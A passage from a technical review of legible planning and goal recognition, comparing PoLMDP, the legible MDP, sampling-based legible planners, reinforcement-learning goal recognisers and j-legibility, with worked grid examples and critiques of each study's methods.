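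The failure rate was clearly lower only in the two smallest mazes, so the legible MDP was already failing often in the 625-cell maze with few goals. Within this range, maze size seems to have mattered more than the number of goals, which fits the way beliefs multiply along a route.

Because of the failures, the two methods completed very different numbers of runs. To compare them on equal numbers, Faria and colleagues kept 100 pairs per setting, the largest number available in every setting. They discarded the slowest runs, and if more than 100 remained, they chose among them at random.

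This trimming removes every run that reached the two-hour limit. All of those runs belonged to the legible MDP, so the reported averages make it look faster than it was. In a setting where 60% of its runs failed, its average over all 250 pairs would be at least 72 minutes even if every successful run had taken no time. The large mazes also lost far more runs than the small ones, so the legible MDP's average time appears to grow more slowly with maze size than it really does.

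PoLMDP was still faster on the trimmed data, and its running time grew much more slowly with the number of states. The bias disfavors PoLMDP, so the finding that it is faster holds, but the averages do not measure how much faster it is.

Trimming weakens the comparison of legibility more seriously. As the number of goals varied, each method scored slightly better on its own measure of legibility, with no significant difference between them. This result covers only pairs that the legible MDP could solve, and probably the easier ones among those. On harder problems, where a planner that tracks beliefs might have more to gain, there are no legible MDP solutions to compare.

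The legible MDP was solved with UCT, which can recommend an action after any number of simulated runs. The failure rate therefore also depends partly on how much simulation the test required before accepting a solution. The comparison does not include the belief-rounding algorithms that Miura and colleagues published later, in 2024.

### What people and a learning program inferred

Faria and colleagues then tested whether people could infer the robot's goal from the resulting behaviour. They recruited 150 participants on Prolific, an online research platform, and presented the study as a guessing game. Each participant watched ten short videos of a robot moving through a maze with six coloured areas. The robot followed PoLMDP policies for some participants and ordinary optimal policies for the others. Participants could stop a video as soon as they thought they knew which area the robot was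 heading for, then named the area and rated their confidence.

| Measure | PoLMDP | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 85% | 70% |
| Average time to predict | 15.67 seconds | 18.22 seconds |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 6.08 | 5.78 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The time measure partly repeats the accuracy measure, because a wrong answer was scored as taking the full length of the video. The accuracy test also appears to treat about 1,500 predictions as independent, although each person made ten. Even if each person's ten answers carried only as much information as one, the gap of 15 percentage points would still be about 2.2 standard errors.

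This is better evidence of legibility than a simulated observer can provide, and the gain in accuracy is large. But the study compared PoLMDP only with ordinary planning, so it doesn't show whether people read a PoLMDP agent as easily as one that tracks their beliefs.

A second experiment replaced people with inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers an agent's reward function from examples of its behaviour. The experiment used four 10 by 10 mazes with six goals each. In one test, the learning program received sets of 20 unconnected examples, each pairing a random state with the action the agent would take there. It identified the right goal 80% of the time after five examples from a PoLMDP policy, compared with seven from an optimal policy. After about 12 examples, the two policies' examples were equally informative.

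In the other test, the program saw complete routes one step at a time. PoLMDP's examples were slightly more informative early on, but the difference was not significant. Faria did not find this surprising, since successive steps towards a goal lead the learner there under either policy. The result still counts against the method, because legibility is meant to help an observer who watches a route unfold. PoLMDP did best when the examples were unrelated to each other, which is also how its score treats them.

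### What the score leaves out

Faria justifies scoring each step separately by arguing that each decision in an MDP is an independent event, so the probability of an action in a state does not depend on what came before. This is true for an agent whose goal is fixed, but for an observer who doesn't know the goal, the probability does depend on earlier actions, because each one is evidence about the goal.

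In the three-goal grid used earlier, moving right from (0,0) was more informative if the observer had nearly ruled out C, and moving up was more informative if the observer had nearly ruled out A. PoLMDP gives both steps a score of 0.47 for B, whatever the observer has seen, so a planner that uses this score cannot choose between them based on what the observer has nearly ruled out.

PoLMDP also differs from the softmax observer within a single step. The softmax observer divides exp(βQ) by a sum over actions, whereas PoLMDP divides it by a sum over goals and so compares the Q-values of different goals directly. A nearby goal has higher Q-values than a distant one for almost any action.

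The two-goal grid shows the effect if goal A moves from (−3,4) to (−1,4). The agent is still at (0,0), each step costs 1, β = 1, and the true goal is still B at (3,4). A is now five steps away and B is seven. A step up lies on a shortest path to either goal, so it should tell the observer nothing. After the step, A is four steps away and B is six, so the Q-values are −5 for A and −7 for B. PoLMDP gives the step a score of

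exp(−7) / (exp(−7) + exp(−5)) = 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12

The softmax observer first works out how probable the step is for each goal. For A, the steps up and left have a Q-value of −5 and the steps right and down have −7. The probability of a step up is therefore

exp(−5) / (2 exp(−5) + 2 exp(−7)) ≈ 0.44

For B, the steps up and right have a value of −7 and the steps left and down have a value of −9. Every value is lower by 2, and this difference cancels, so the probability of a step up is again 0.44. An observer who began with equal beliefs still has equal beliefs.

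| First step | PoLMDP score for B | Softmax observer's belief in B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Up | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Down | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Left | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The steps rank in the same order in both columns, as they always do within one state when there are two goals, but the level of the scores differs. PoLMDP's score equals the belief of a softmax observer who starts the step giving B a probability of only 0.12, because A is nearer. At the next step, this observer would forget the agent's earlier behaviour and start again from the distances at the new position.

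Score levels matter because the planner adds scores across states. A PoLMDP agent loses score whenever it is near a wrong goal, even if its actions there give no evidence for that goal. Compared with an agent planning for a softmax observer, it therefore has an extra reason to keep away from nearby wrong goals.

Dragan and Srinivasa's trajectory score, which PoLMDP adapts, avoids this problem. It has one term for the distance from the current position to the goal and another for the distance from the start to the goal. PoLMDP omits the second term. In the example, that term is e⁷ for B and e⁵ for A, so restoring it multiplies the odds on B by e². The score for the upward step then rises from 0.12 back to 0.50.

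If all the goals are equally far from the start, the missing terms are equal, so omitting them changes nothing. With A back at (−3,4), the PoLMDP scores for one and then two steps right are 0.88 and 0.98, the same as the path-based observer's beliefs. PoLMDP can reflect earlier moves in this case because the agent's position contains the relevant information about them. But in a maze with randomly chosen starting positions, the goals will rarely be equally far away.

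Two repairs take little computation, but each has a drawback. Restoring the term for the starting distance keeps the problem an ordinary MDP, but the resulting policy is correct for only one starting position. Replacing exp(βQ) with the softmax probabilities works from any starting position, but discards what the agent's position reveals about its earlier moves. In the original grid, a step up that follows a step right would then score 0.50 instead of 0.88.

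In a grid with step costs, the score also gives the agent little reason to finish. Once the agent is in the column below B, A is always six steps further away than B, so every step up the column scores 0.998. If the run ends at B, an agent that collects a positive score at each step scores more by pacing than by finishing. A designer can prevent this by discounting future rewards in each goal's Q-function and giving a reward for every step spent at that goal. The score is then highest at the goal itself, so an agent that can stay there has a reason to arrive.

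### Picking the most legible of many plans

PoLMDP does not track beliefs but still computes a value for every state of the world. Many planning tasks have too many states for that. Researchers usually describe such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which represents a state as a set of facts and an action by the facts it requires and the facts it changes. Existing planners can find an efficient sequence of actions from such a description without listing all the states.

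In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström use these planners to produce legible plans, but they do not compare their approach with PoLMDP. The paper is undated but is probably from about 2021. Its newest references are from 2020, and in a nearly identical copy on Persiani's university page, they give August 2021 as the date they accessed their data.

Persiani and Hellström's observer also uses a planner to infer goals. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, had already shown that slightly modified planning algorithms can produce a probability distribution over goals. For each candidate goal, Persiani and Hellström compute the minimum cost of a plan that reaches it and the minimum cost of one that also includes the observed actions. The ratio R of the first cost to the second is 1 if the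 actions fit an optimal plan for the goal and falls towards 0 as they become more wasteful. The probability of the observed actions given the goal is proportional to exp(R/τ), where the temperature τ roughly corresponds to 1/β.

Because R compares each goal with its own optimal plan, this observer is not biased towards nearby goals as PoLMDP is. In the grid with A at (−1,4), a first step up gives ratios of 5/5 for A and 7/7 for B, so the belief stays at 0.50.

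Finding the most legible plan exactly would require an exhaustive search, because legibility can rise or fall from one step to the next. Persiani and Hellström search a sample instead:

1. A diverse planner produces k different plans for the true goal. It finds one plan, forbids it, and searches again.
2. The program converts each plan into what the observer would see of it.
3. It computes the observer's belief after every step and averages the legibility of the steps with equal weight.
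4. It subtracts a penalty proportional to the plan's length and keeps the plan with the best result.

The quality of the answer depends on which plans are sampled. An open grid with a goal ten cells to the right and ten cells up has 184,756 shortest paths, and k is at most 200 in the tests. The output is also a fixed plan that doesn't specify what to do if an action fails, whereas a PoLMDP policy specifies an action for every state.

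Persiani and Hellström tested the method in nine standard planning domains, with ten random problems in each. They picked the true goal at random from four candidates. They report a legibility gain, which is the legibility of the chosen plan divided by that of the optimal plan, and a cost gain, which is the same ratio for plan length. These definitions follow the paper's equations, though one caption swaps the names. The results, averaged over the domains, were as follows.

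| Length penalty | Ratio | k = 50 | k = 100 | k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Legibility gain | 1.31 | 1.43 | 1.54 |
| None | Cost gain | 1.36 | 1.47 | 2.09 |
| 0.01 | Legibility gain | 1.13 | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| 0.01 | Cost gain | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.36 |
| 0.1 | Legibility gain | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | Cost gain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a penalty, increasing k from 100 to 200 raised the average legibility gain by 0.11 and the average cost gain by 0.62. With a penalty of 0.1, the method almost always returned a plan close to the optimal one. The legibility gains are ratios of a score based on cross-entropy, so a gain of 1.54 does not mean that the observer is 54% more likely to name the right goal.

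These averages combine domains with very different results. The next table gives legibility gain and cost gain for each domain with k = 200 and an observer who sees everything.

| Domain | No penalty: legibility | No penalty: cost | Penalty 0.01: legibility | Penalty 0.01: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks world | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
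| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Satellite | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Miconic (lifts) | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the campus domain, plans that were 10% longer were 32% more legible on this measure, but in the grid domain, plans that were 35% longer gained almost nothing. Persiani and Hellström write that they could always make plans more legible by making them longer, but in intrusion detection the 200 plans gave no gain when the observer saw everything.

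Blocks world was the most extreme case. Optimal plans there average about 15 actions, so a cost gain of 6.24 means plans of roughly 95 actions. Persiani and Hellström attribute this to loops, in which the agent repeats actions that raise its legibility without bringing it closer to the goal. They saw the same thing in logistics and conclude that the length penalty is necessary.

The cost ratio can reward loops. Suppose the agent in the grid with A at (−1,4) steps down from the start and then back up. This wastes two steps, so the ratio is 5/7 for A and 7/9 for B. B's ratio is larger because two wasted steps are a smaller share of a longer trip. With τ = 0.1, the observer's belief in B rises from 0.50 to 0.65, and after three such loops it reaches 0.70. The path-based observer of Dragan and Srinivasa uses cost differences instead of ratios, so its belief would stay at 0.50.

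Persiani and Hellström also varied how much the observer sees. They deleted a random share of the plan's actions and action details, such as which block the agent picked up, and let the observer assume that other actions had happened in between. The table shows the legibility gain without a length penalty, again for k = 200.

| Share deleted | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
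| Logistics | 3.08 | 1.70 | 1.53 | 1.31 | 1.15 |
| Blocks world | 2.44 | 3.03 | 2.91 | 2.14 | 1.59 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.99 | 1.44 | 1.23 | 1.09 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.12 |

Deleting observations makes the remaining ones compatible with more plans, and so with more goals. This removed most of the advantage of planning legibly in logistics but increased it in intrusion detection. Persiani and Hellström hypothesize that missing observations do less damage where some actions serve only one goal, since the actions that remain still point to it. They conclude that it is hard to predict how legibility will behave on real data.

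The gain is measured relative to the optimal plan, which can also become harder to read when observations are missing, so a rising gain does not mean that the observer learned more from an incomplete view. In the grid domain, the gain rose from 1.03 to 1.12 while the plans grew from 1.35 to 2.59 times the optimal length.

A robot would have to estimate what an observer will miss, but the planner in these tests scored its plans with the same deletions that affected the simulated observer. Persiani and Hellström did not test human observers, and they leave to future work whether their cost ratio matches human judgement.

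They report no running times either, but the number of planning problems can be estimated. The program must solve a new one for each plan, step and candidate goal. In logistics, where an optimal plan has about 31 actions, 200 plans and four goals require solving at least 25,000 problems. This number is proportional to the number of candidate goals, so 100 goals would require at least 625,000.

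## What happens when the goals number hundreds or form a continuum?

The experiments that produced legible behaviour used at most ten candidate goals. Many ordinary tasks allow far more. A robot arm could set a cup down at any point on a table, and a person with eleven lettered blocks can spell hundreds of words. More goals mean more computation for the planner, which faster computers can help with. They also give the observer more possibilities to rule out, and faster computers can't help with that because the evidence has to come from the agent's actions.

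### Computing with a long list

In a maze with 625 cells and five actions, the Q-functions for a thousand goals hold about 3 million values, which any computer can store. Each belief update takes a hundred times as long with a thousand goals as with ten, and a planner that searches ahead repeats the update for every step it simulates. Storage and update time both grow only in proportion to the number of goals.

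Compound goals are harder because their number grows exponentially. If a household robot's goal is to finish some combination of ten chores, there are 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 possible goals, and with twenty chores there are more than a million. The number of states grows too, because the planner has to record which chores the robot has finished. With ten chores, the 625 cells become 640,000 states, and separate Q-functions for all 1,023 goals would hold about 3.3 billion values.

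Much of this is repetition. If doing an unnecessary chore does no harm, only the robot's position and its remaining chores matter. One table of about 3.2 million values then covers every goal, but each extra chore still doubles the table's size.

### The evidence an observer needs

To see how a longer list of goals affects the observer, suppose the two-goal grid used earlier now has seven candidate goals, one in each column from −3 to 3 of row 4. The agent still starts at (0,0), each step costs 1, and β = 1. The true goal is still at (3,4), and the observer initially considers all the goals equally likely.

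| Moves so far | Belief in column 3, two goals | Belief in column 3, seven goals | Belief in column 2, seven goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| One right | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Two right | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Three right | 0.998 | 0.79 | 0.17 |

The first step right is an efficient move towards columns 1, 2 and 3, so it is evidence against the goals on the left but doesn't separate the three on the right. Columns 2 and 3 stay tied for longest. Until the agent reaches column 2, the softmax observer gives each of the four possible moves the same probability under both goals, so even a detour can't separate them before the third move. When the agent arrives at (3,4), the observer's belief has reached only 0.96.

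Column 3 is also the easiest case, along with column −3, because all the other goals lie on one side and the agent can move away from them. Column 0 has other goals on both sides, and the only shortest route to it is straight up, which gives a belief of 0.21 after one step and 0.53 on arrival.

The score that Faria and colleagues use falls even further. For the first step right, column 3 gets 0.07, because the score is higher for nearby goals and several of the new ones are nearer. For any action, the scores of all the goals add up to 1, so the average score is one divided by the number of goals.

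Identifying one of N equally likely goals takes log2 N bits of information, which is 1 bit for two goals, 2.8 bits for seven and 10 bits for the 1,023 combinations of chores. A first step to the right supplies 0.95 bits in the seven-goal grid, slightly more than the 0.82 bits it supplies with two goals. The observer is still less certain after that step with seven goals, because she needs almost three times as much information as with two.

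The number of possible move sequences limits how fast any agent can supply these bits. With four possible moves and no chance events, there are 4^T sequences of T moves. The observer's beliefs in all the goals add up to 1 after each sequence, so they add up to 4^T across all sequences. The N possible goals share this total, so the observer's belief in the true goal, averaged over those N goals, cannot exceed 4^T/N. With 1,023 goals, the limit is 0.06 after three moves and 0.25 after four. An agent can make one goal obvious sooner, but this leaves less of the total for the others.

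This limit holds for every observer model and every planner, and real agents usually do much worse. In the seven-goal grid, the limit after one move is 0.57, but the best first move for each goal gives an average belief of only 0.27. To reach the limit, the agent and the observer would need to agree on a code, such as a step down meaning column −1. An observer who instead expects efficient movement would take the step down for a mistake.

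With compound goals, the observer also has to learn which tasks the agent will skip. A robot that has finished three of ten chores could still have any of 128 goals, since it may or may not do each of the other seven. It can give some evidence by walking past a chore without doing it, but the observer can be certain only when the robot stops.

In *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*, Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2025) measure the ambiguity of their test problems by worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an optimal agent can take before an observer can tell its goal. In their open grids, this was 6 steps of a 9-step route. In a simulation of a robot arm reaching for coloured spheres, it was 1 step with two spheres, 4 with three and 7 with four. They deliberately chose ambiguous layouts, so the increase may not come from the number of goals alone. An agent could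 reveal its goal sooner by taking a longer route.

If the goals form a continuum, the observer can never become certain of one exact point, because each point has a probability of zero. A planner must instead use either the probability of a small region around the goal or the distance between the goal and the observer's best guess. Suppose an agent can move in any direction, and its goal may be any point on the line from (−3,4) to (3,4). It walks straight from (0,0) to (3,4), while the path-based observer of Dragan and Srinivasa infers its goal from the length of its path. She gives the half-unit stretch next to the true goal a probability of 0.08 at the start, 0.18 halfway there, and 0.51 on arrival. These figures depend on how strongly she expects short paths, but neighbouring points are always hard to tell apart because the paths to them are nearly the same.

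### Learning to recognise goals

Reinforcement learning can replace some of the planning for each goal. An agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, without a hand-written model of the environment. Researchers have applied this mainly to goal recognition, in which a program watches an agent and infers its goal. A legible planner needs the same inference for its observer model, but it must also choose actions that make the inference easy.

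In *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022) learn one table of Q-values for each candidate goal. The program trains for only 500 attempts per goal, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. It then compares an observed route with each table and picks the goal that fits best. One version measures fit by adding up the Q-values of the observed actions, and another by how probable the actions are under each goal's policy.

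Amado and colleagues tested these versions on 210 problems, each with four candidate goals, from the blocks world, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and a grid. Given every step of an optimal route, the version based on action probabilities always found the true goal. Given a random tenth of the steps, it found the goal in 80% to 90% of the problems, depending on the domain. It was less reliable when the agent made mistakes. In the blocks world, with half the steps hidden and four wasted actions on the route, it found the goal half the time, while the version that adds up Q-values found it 90% of the time.

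The tables make recognition fast because the program only has to look up values. Amado and colleagues acknowledge that learning the tables takes more computation than running a planner once for each goal. The program learns them only once, though, so the extra computation is worthwhile if the same goals come up repeatedly. The work still grows in proportion to the number of goals, since a thousand goals need a thousand tables.

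DRACO, a program by Nageris and colleagues, replaces the tables with neural networks. For each goal, it trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate how good each state is. A network can treat similar states alike, so DRACO can work directly from images or from the continuous positions of a robot arm. A table has to divide a continuous space into cells and learn each cell separately. In the tests, the tabular method needed 3,190 MB of storage and about 18 hours of training on average, while DRACO needed 8 MB and 13.5 minutes.

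Although DRACO worked with continuous positions, it still chose from a list of two to four goals. Nageris and colleagues cite having to learn a new policy for each goal as a limitation. Even if the 13.5 minutes covered four goals, a thousand goals would take about 56 hours at the same rate.

Closely spaced goals would also be hard to tell apart. DRACO can work with policies that aren't optimal, but an agent's behaviour has to resemble the policy for its own goal more than the policy for any other. Seen from 30 cm away, two spheres 1 cm apart lie in directions that differ by about 2 degrees. From 5 cm away, the difference is about 11 degrees. If the errors in the learned policies are larger than the difference at 30 cm, DRACO can't tell the spheres apart until the arm is closer, even if the arm moves perfectly.

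The choice of success measure matters more as the number of goals grows. Both studies report accuracy over all the candidate goals, so a program also gets credit for each wrong goal it rejects. In a maze with three goals, DRACO found the true goal in 60% of the problems when it saw a tenth of the steps, but its reported accuracy was 73%. With a hundred goals, a program that named one wrong goal every time would be 98% accurate. When there are many goals, the share of problems in which the program finds the true goal is more informative, and both studies report that too.

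Different recognisers can also have very different confidence in their predictions after observing the same routes. In the grid problems, Nageris and colleagues measured the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals, as a share of the higher one. It averaged 71% for DRACO, but only 9% for the tabular method and 13% for a method that runs a planner for each goal. A legible planner would therefore score the same behaviour very differently depending on which of these programs it used as its observer model.

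A goal-conditioned value function could remove the need to train separately for each goal. It is a single network that estimates the Q-value from the state, action and goal. After training on a sample of goals, it can estimate values for other goals, including points in a continuous space. A legible planner could use these estimates directly in the softmax formula. Nageris and colleagues suggest such networks, which they call universal value functions, as a possible remedy, but they didn't test them.

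Even with a shared network, a legible planner would have to evaluate the network for every candidate goal each time it updated the belief. The network's errors would also matter more than they do for an agent that simply acts, because the softmax formula is exponential in the Q-values. At β = 1, an error of 1 in one action's Q-value can change the odds on a goal by a factor of up to 2.7, and consistent errors accumulate over a route.

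Another way to reuse training is to transfer what a program has learned about some goals to new ones. Shamir, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *ODGR*, argue that recognisers based on reinforcement learning handle only goals fixed in advance and scale poorly to large sets. They define a version of the problem in which the goals can change, and show that transfer learning can solve it in a navigation task. A program could also learn a metric, a measure of distance that places routes to the same goal close together. A new goal would then need only an example route instead of a full training run. A legible planner could choose a route whose early part is far, by this metric, from the example routes to other goals.

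The experiments of Amado, Nageris, Shamir and their colleagues all concern recognition. None uses the learned models to choose legible actions, so they show that an observer model can run with little compute, but not that a planner can use it successfully.

### Considering only a few goals at a time

A planner can also avoid the full sum by comparing the true goal with a sample of the others, but a random sample works badly if only a few of them matter. In the seven-goal grid, the correct belief in column 3 after two steps right is 0.43. Suppose the planner samples two of the other six goals and counts each three times to represent all six. If it draws columns 0 and −2, it computes a belief of 0.87, because it has missed column 2, the only other goal that fits the route as well as column 3. A random pair misses column 2 two times out of three, so the planner would often greatly overestimate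 how clear its behaviour is.

In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied how people infer a goal from hundreds of possibilities. Participants played a game called Block Words, in which they watched someone stack lettered blocks and tried to guess the word being spelled. It could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left 145 to 807 possible words depending on the scenario. Identifying one of 807 equally likely words takes 9.7 bits of information.

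The exact method considers every word from the start, and its computing time is proportional to the number of words, the planning effort for each and the number of steps. The program of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues keeps at most N words in mind, with N between 2 and 50, and updates them after each action:

1. It proposes N new words that would complete the letters already stacked, using statistics of which letters tend to follow each other.
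2. It simulates how someone spelling each new word would have acted from the beginning, and gives more weight to words that explain the observed actions well. It also corrects for how likely it was to propose each word.
3. It adjusts the weights of the older words to fit the latest action.
4. It draws N words from the combined collection according to their weights, and discards the rest.

For example, if someone puts I on top of a stack that reads NK, the program may propose PINK. If they then put T on the loose P, PINK becomes unlikely, because a person spelling it would have no reason to cover the P. A program that only completed words would still rate PINK as a good guess.

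With 807 words and up to 100 search steps for each, the exact method may take 80,700 search steps whenever the imagined agent revises its plan. A program with N = 2 needs much less computation because it considers at most two old and two new words at a time, although it has to replay the earlier actions for each new word.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the program's guesses with those of 100 people in 16 scenarios, using a similarity scale on which 1 means the guesses are identical.

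| Compared with people's average guesses | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Exact inference over all words | 0.31 |
| Completing words without checking the actions | 0.30 to 0.32 |
| Proposing words and checking them (N from 2 to 50) | 0.33 to 0.36 |
| Another group of people | 0.44 |

The combined program matched people's responses most closely, and its best setting was N = 2. But it beat exact inference only slightly, and the researchers tuned it to the same responses they used for the comparison. The stronger evidence comes from scenarios where the obvious completions don't fit the actions. People were considerably more accurate in these scenarios than the program that only completed words, so they were apparently checking their guesses against the actions.

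Both people and programs found the game hard. On average, the combined program gave the true word a probability of only 0.15 with two samples and about 0.18 with ten or more. We would expect such a small gain if the early moves contain too little evidence.

This program only recognises goals, but its results suggest what legible behaviour would require when the list of possible goals is long. People in the study tended to stay with an early guess when the first few moves suggested the wrong word. A legible agent should therefore start with a fragment that quickly brings the right word to mind, and avoid making fragments of other common words, even if an exact observer would soon discount those words.

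Planning for an observer who samples her hypotheses would be harder in one respect. The legible MDP assumes that the action and the new state determine the observer's next belief exactly. This observer can form different beliefs from the same actions, so the planner would have to average over many possible observers. But the planner knows the true goal, so it can look specifically for the other goals that people are most likely to confuse with it.

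### Aiming for less than the exact goal

Some observers don't need to know the exact goal. Someone deciding which side of a table to clear only needs to know which half the robot will use. A planner can therefore aim to narrow the goals down to a small group, which takes fewer bits of information. Narrowing 1,023 goals down to eight takes about 7 bits, while identifying a single goal takes about 10.

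Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, define a plan as j-legible if the observer's information at the end is consistent with at most j of the candidate goals. The observer knows how the agent's actions work but sees only part of what happens, such as the kind of action and not the object involved. She tracks all the states the world could be in, and a goal remains possible if at least one of them satisfies it.

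Their example is a port that has to load a particular crate onto a ship and also take in new cargo. Doing these in either order is equally efficient. An observer knows which crates were there at the start, but after that she learns only that something was loaded or that more cargo arrived. If the port loads the crate first, she can work out which one is missing from the original stock. If the new cargo arrives first, she no longer knows what the stock contains and can't tell which crate went onto the ship.

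Finding a j-legible plan is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with exponentially growing memory. The difficulty comes from the observer's partial view combined with a compact description of the world, not from the number of goals, since the proof needs only two. With n yes-or-no facts, there are 2^n states, and the observer's information can be any set of them. Adding a goal mainly gives the planner one more condition to check against this set.

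Unlike the recognition programs, Kulkarni and colleagues' method produces behaviour. They tested it on 50 random problems in each of three planning domains and compared the results with the shortest plans for the true goal.

| Domain | Average time, j-legible | Average time, shortest plan | Average length, j-legible | Average length, shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 214 seconds | 1 second | 12.4 | 9.6 |
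| Logistics | 248 seconds | 8 seconds | 27.3 | 23.7 |
| Driverlog (drivers and trucks) | 186 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 13.5 | 11.2 |

On average, the plans were 15% to 29% longer than the shortest ones and took far longer to compute. These averages exclude 25 of the 150 problems because the search for a legible plan, or for a plan that hides the goal, exceeded the 20-minute limit.

The tests give little evidence of how the planner would handle long lists of goals. It worked with three goals and had to rule out only one, which takes about 0.6 bits of information. Narrowing a hundred goals down to two would take 5.6 bits. The definition also applies only to the end of the plan, and Kulkarni and colleagues assume that the observer receives her information after the agent has finished. A plan could therefore meet the condition only at its last action, leaving a person who watches it unfold uncertain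 until then. To make the goal clear early, a planner would have to require that at most j goals remain possible after some early step.

A softmax observer reasons with probabilities and never rules out any goal completely, so a planner could instead count the goals whose probability is above a threshold, or measure the total probability of a chosen group of goals.

In the seven-goal grid, the total probability of a group of goals rises quickly. After one step right, the observer gives column 3 a probability of 0.28, but columns 1 to 3 together 0.83. After two steps, that total is 0.96. In the continuous example, she gives the right half of the line a probability of 0.81 when the agent is halfway there.

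In a 2018 preprint with the same title, Kulkarni and colleagues describe a robot that can reveal the type of its goal in this way. The robot can build chairs or tables, and an observer learns only what type of component it is holding. Chairs and tables both have legs, so she learns nothing about the goal if the robot starts with the legs. If it starts with a seat or a back, she learns that it is building a chair, whichever chair that is. Kulkarni and colleagues also ran legible plans for a cooking task on a physical robot.

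A planner using the legible MDP can make a group of goals legible instead of a single goal. It only needs to replace the observer's belief in the true goal with her total belief in the group that contains it. The rest of the calculation stays the same, including the sum over all the goals, unless each group is simple enough to have its own Q-function. A robot could also make the group legible first and then the exact goal, once few enough rival goals remain to tell apart.

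The choice of groups affects how well this works. If the seven columns form a left group of −3 to 0 and a right group of 1 to 3, an agent heading for column 0 will struggle to show that its goal is in the left group. Stepping left would suggest a goal further left, while going straight up favours the left group only slightly. Goals on either side of a boundary remain as hard to separate as any other neighbours, so groups work best where there are natural gaps between goals, as between chairs and tables.

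## What if the true goal is not on the observer's list, or the observer is modelled wrongly?

A planner can shorten the list of candidate goals to save computation, or group the goals so that the observer has less to work out. Either way, the planner assumes that the true goal is on the list. Bayes' rule divides all the observer's belief among the listed goals, so if the true goal is missing, the other goals receive the probability it should have had.

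### A goal that nobody listed

In the two-goal grid, with A at (−3,4) and B at (3,4), suppose the agent's true goal is an unlisted cell at (5,0). The agent starts at (0,0) and walks straight right. The observer has β = 1 and believes the goal must be A or B. After three steps, she gives B a probability of 0.9975. The fourth step takes the agent past B's column and further from B, yet her probability for B rises to 0.9985.

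At (3,0), an agent heading for B should go up, and the softmax formula gives a step right a probability of 0.096. An agent heading for A should go up or left, and a step right has a probability of only 0.060. The step is a mistake for both goals, but it is slightly more likely for B. Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, so it doesn't matter that both are low. On the fifth step, the probabilities are equal and the belief stays at 0.9985.

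Legible planning cannot correct the observer's error if the true goal is missing from her list. The planner's reward depends on the observer's belief in the true goal, but she gives an unlisted goal a probability of zero, and it stays at zero when she updates by Bayes' rule. Every route therefore earns the same legibility reward.

### A hypothesis for "none of these"

Sreedharan and colleagues add a hypothesis, M0, that the agent's model is none of those the observer expected. Under M0, every possible behaviour has the same small probability, as if the agent acted at random. They note that researchers often use such a hypothesis to allow for events that nobody has seen before.

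In the grid, M0 gives each of the four moves a probability of 0.25. In the table, the observer starts with equal belief in every hypothesis on her list.

| Steps right | Belief in B, only A and B listed | Belief in B, with random behaviour added | Belief in random behaviour | Belief in (5,0), if listed with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
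| 3 | 0.9975 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.9985 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.9985 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.997 |

The first three steps are efficient for B, so random behaviour becomes less probable. Once the agent walks past B, random behaviour becomes the better explanation, and its probability reaches 0.67 by the time the agent arrives. The observer has then learned that neither goal on her list fits, but not what the true goal is. If (5,0) had been on the list, she would have been nearly certain of it.

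The result depends on how readily the observer doubts her list. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that people give M0 a smaller prior probability than the models they expect. If the observer initially gives random behaviour a probability of 0.01 and divides the rest equally between A and B, she still gives B a probability of 0.96 when the agent reaches (5,0).

M0 also changes which routes count as legible. Sreedharan and colleagues describe an office robot whose manager expects it to deliver either coffee or mail. The robot can move only down, left and right, and it cannot visit a cell twice. One long route to the coffee goal makes the mail delivery impossible. If the manager never doubts her list, this route is highly legible, because coffee is the only explanation left. If she allows for M0, the wasteful route makes her suspect that the robot is doing something else. They conclude that behaviour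 the observer cannot explain is also illegible.

Whether M0 exposes wasteful behaviour depends on β. The agent in the earlier example paces between (3,0) and (3,1), below B. At β = 1, the softmax formula gives a step up and back down a probability of 0.068 if the goal is B, compared with 0.0625 for random behaviour, so each round trip slightly raises the odds on B against random behaviour. At β = 2, the probability under B falls to 0.016, and each round trip cuts those odds to about a quarter of their previous value. The odds start to fall at a β of about 1.1, so M0 exposes the pacing only to an observer who expects a fairly careful agent.

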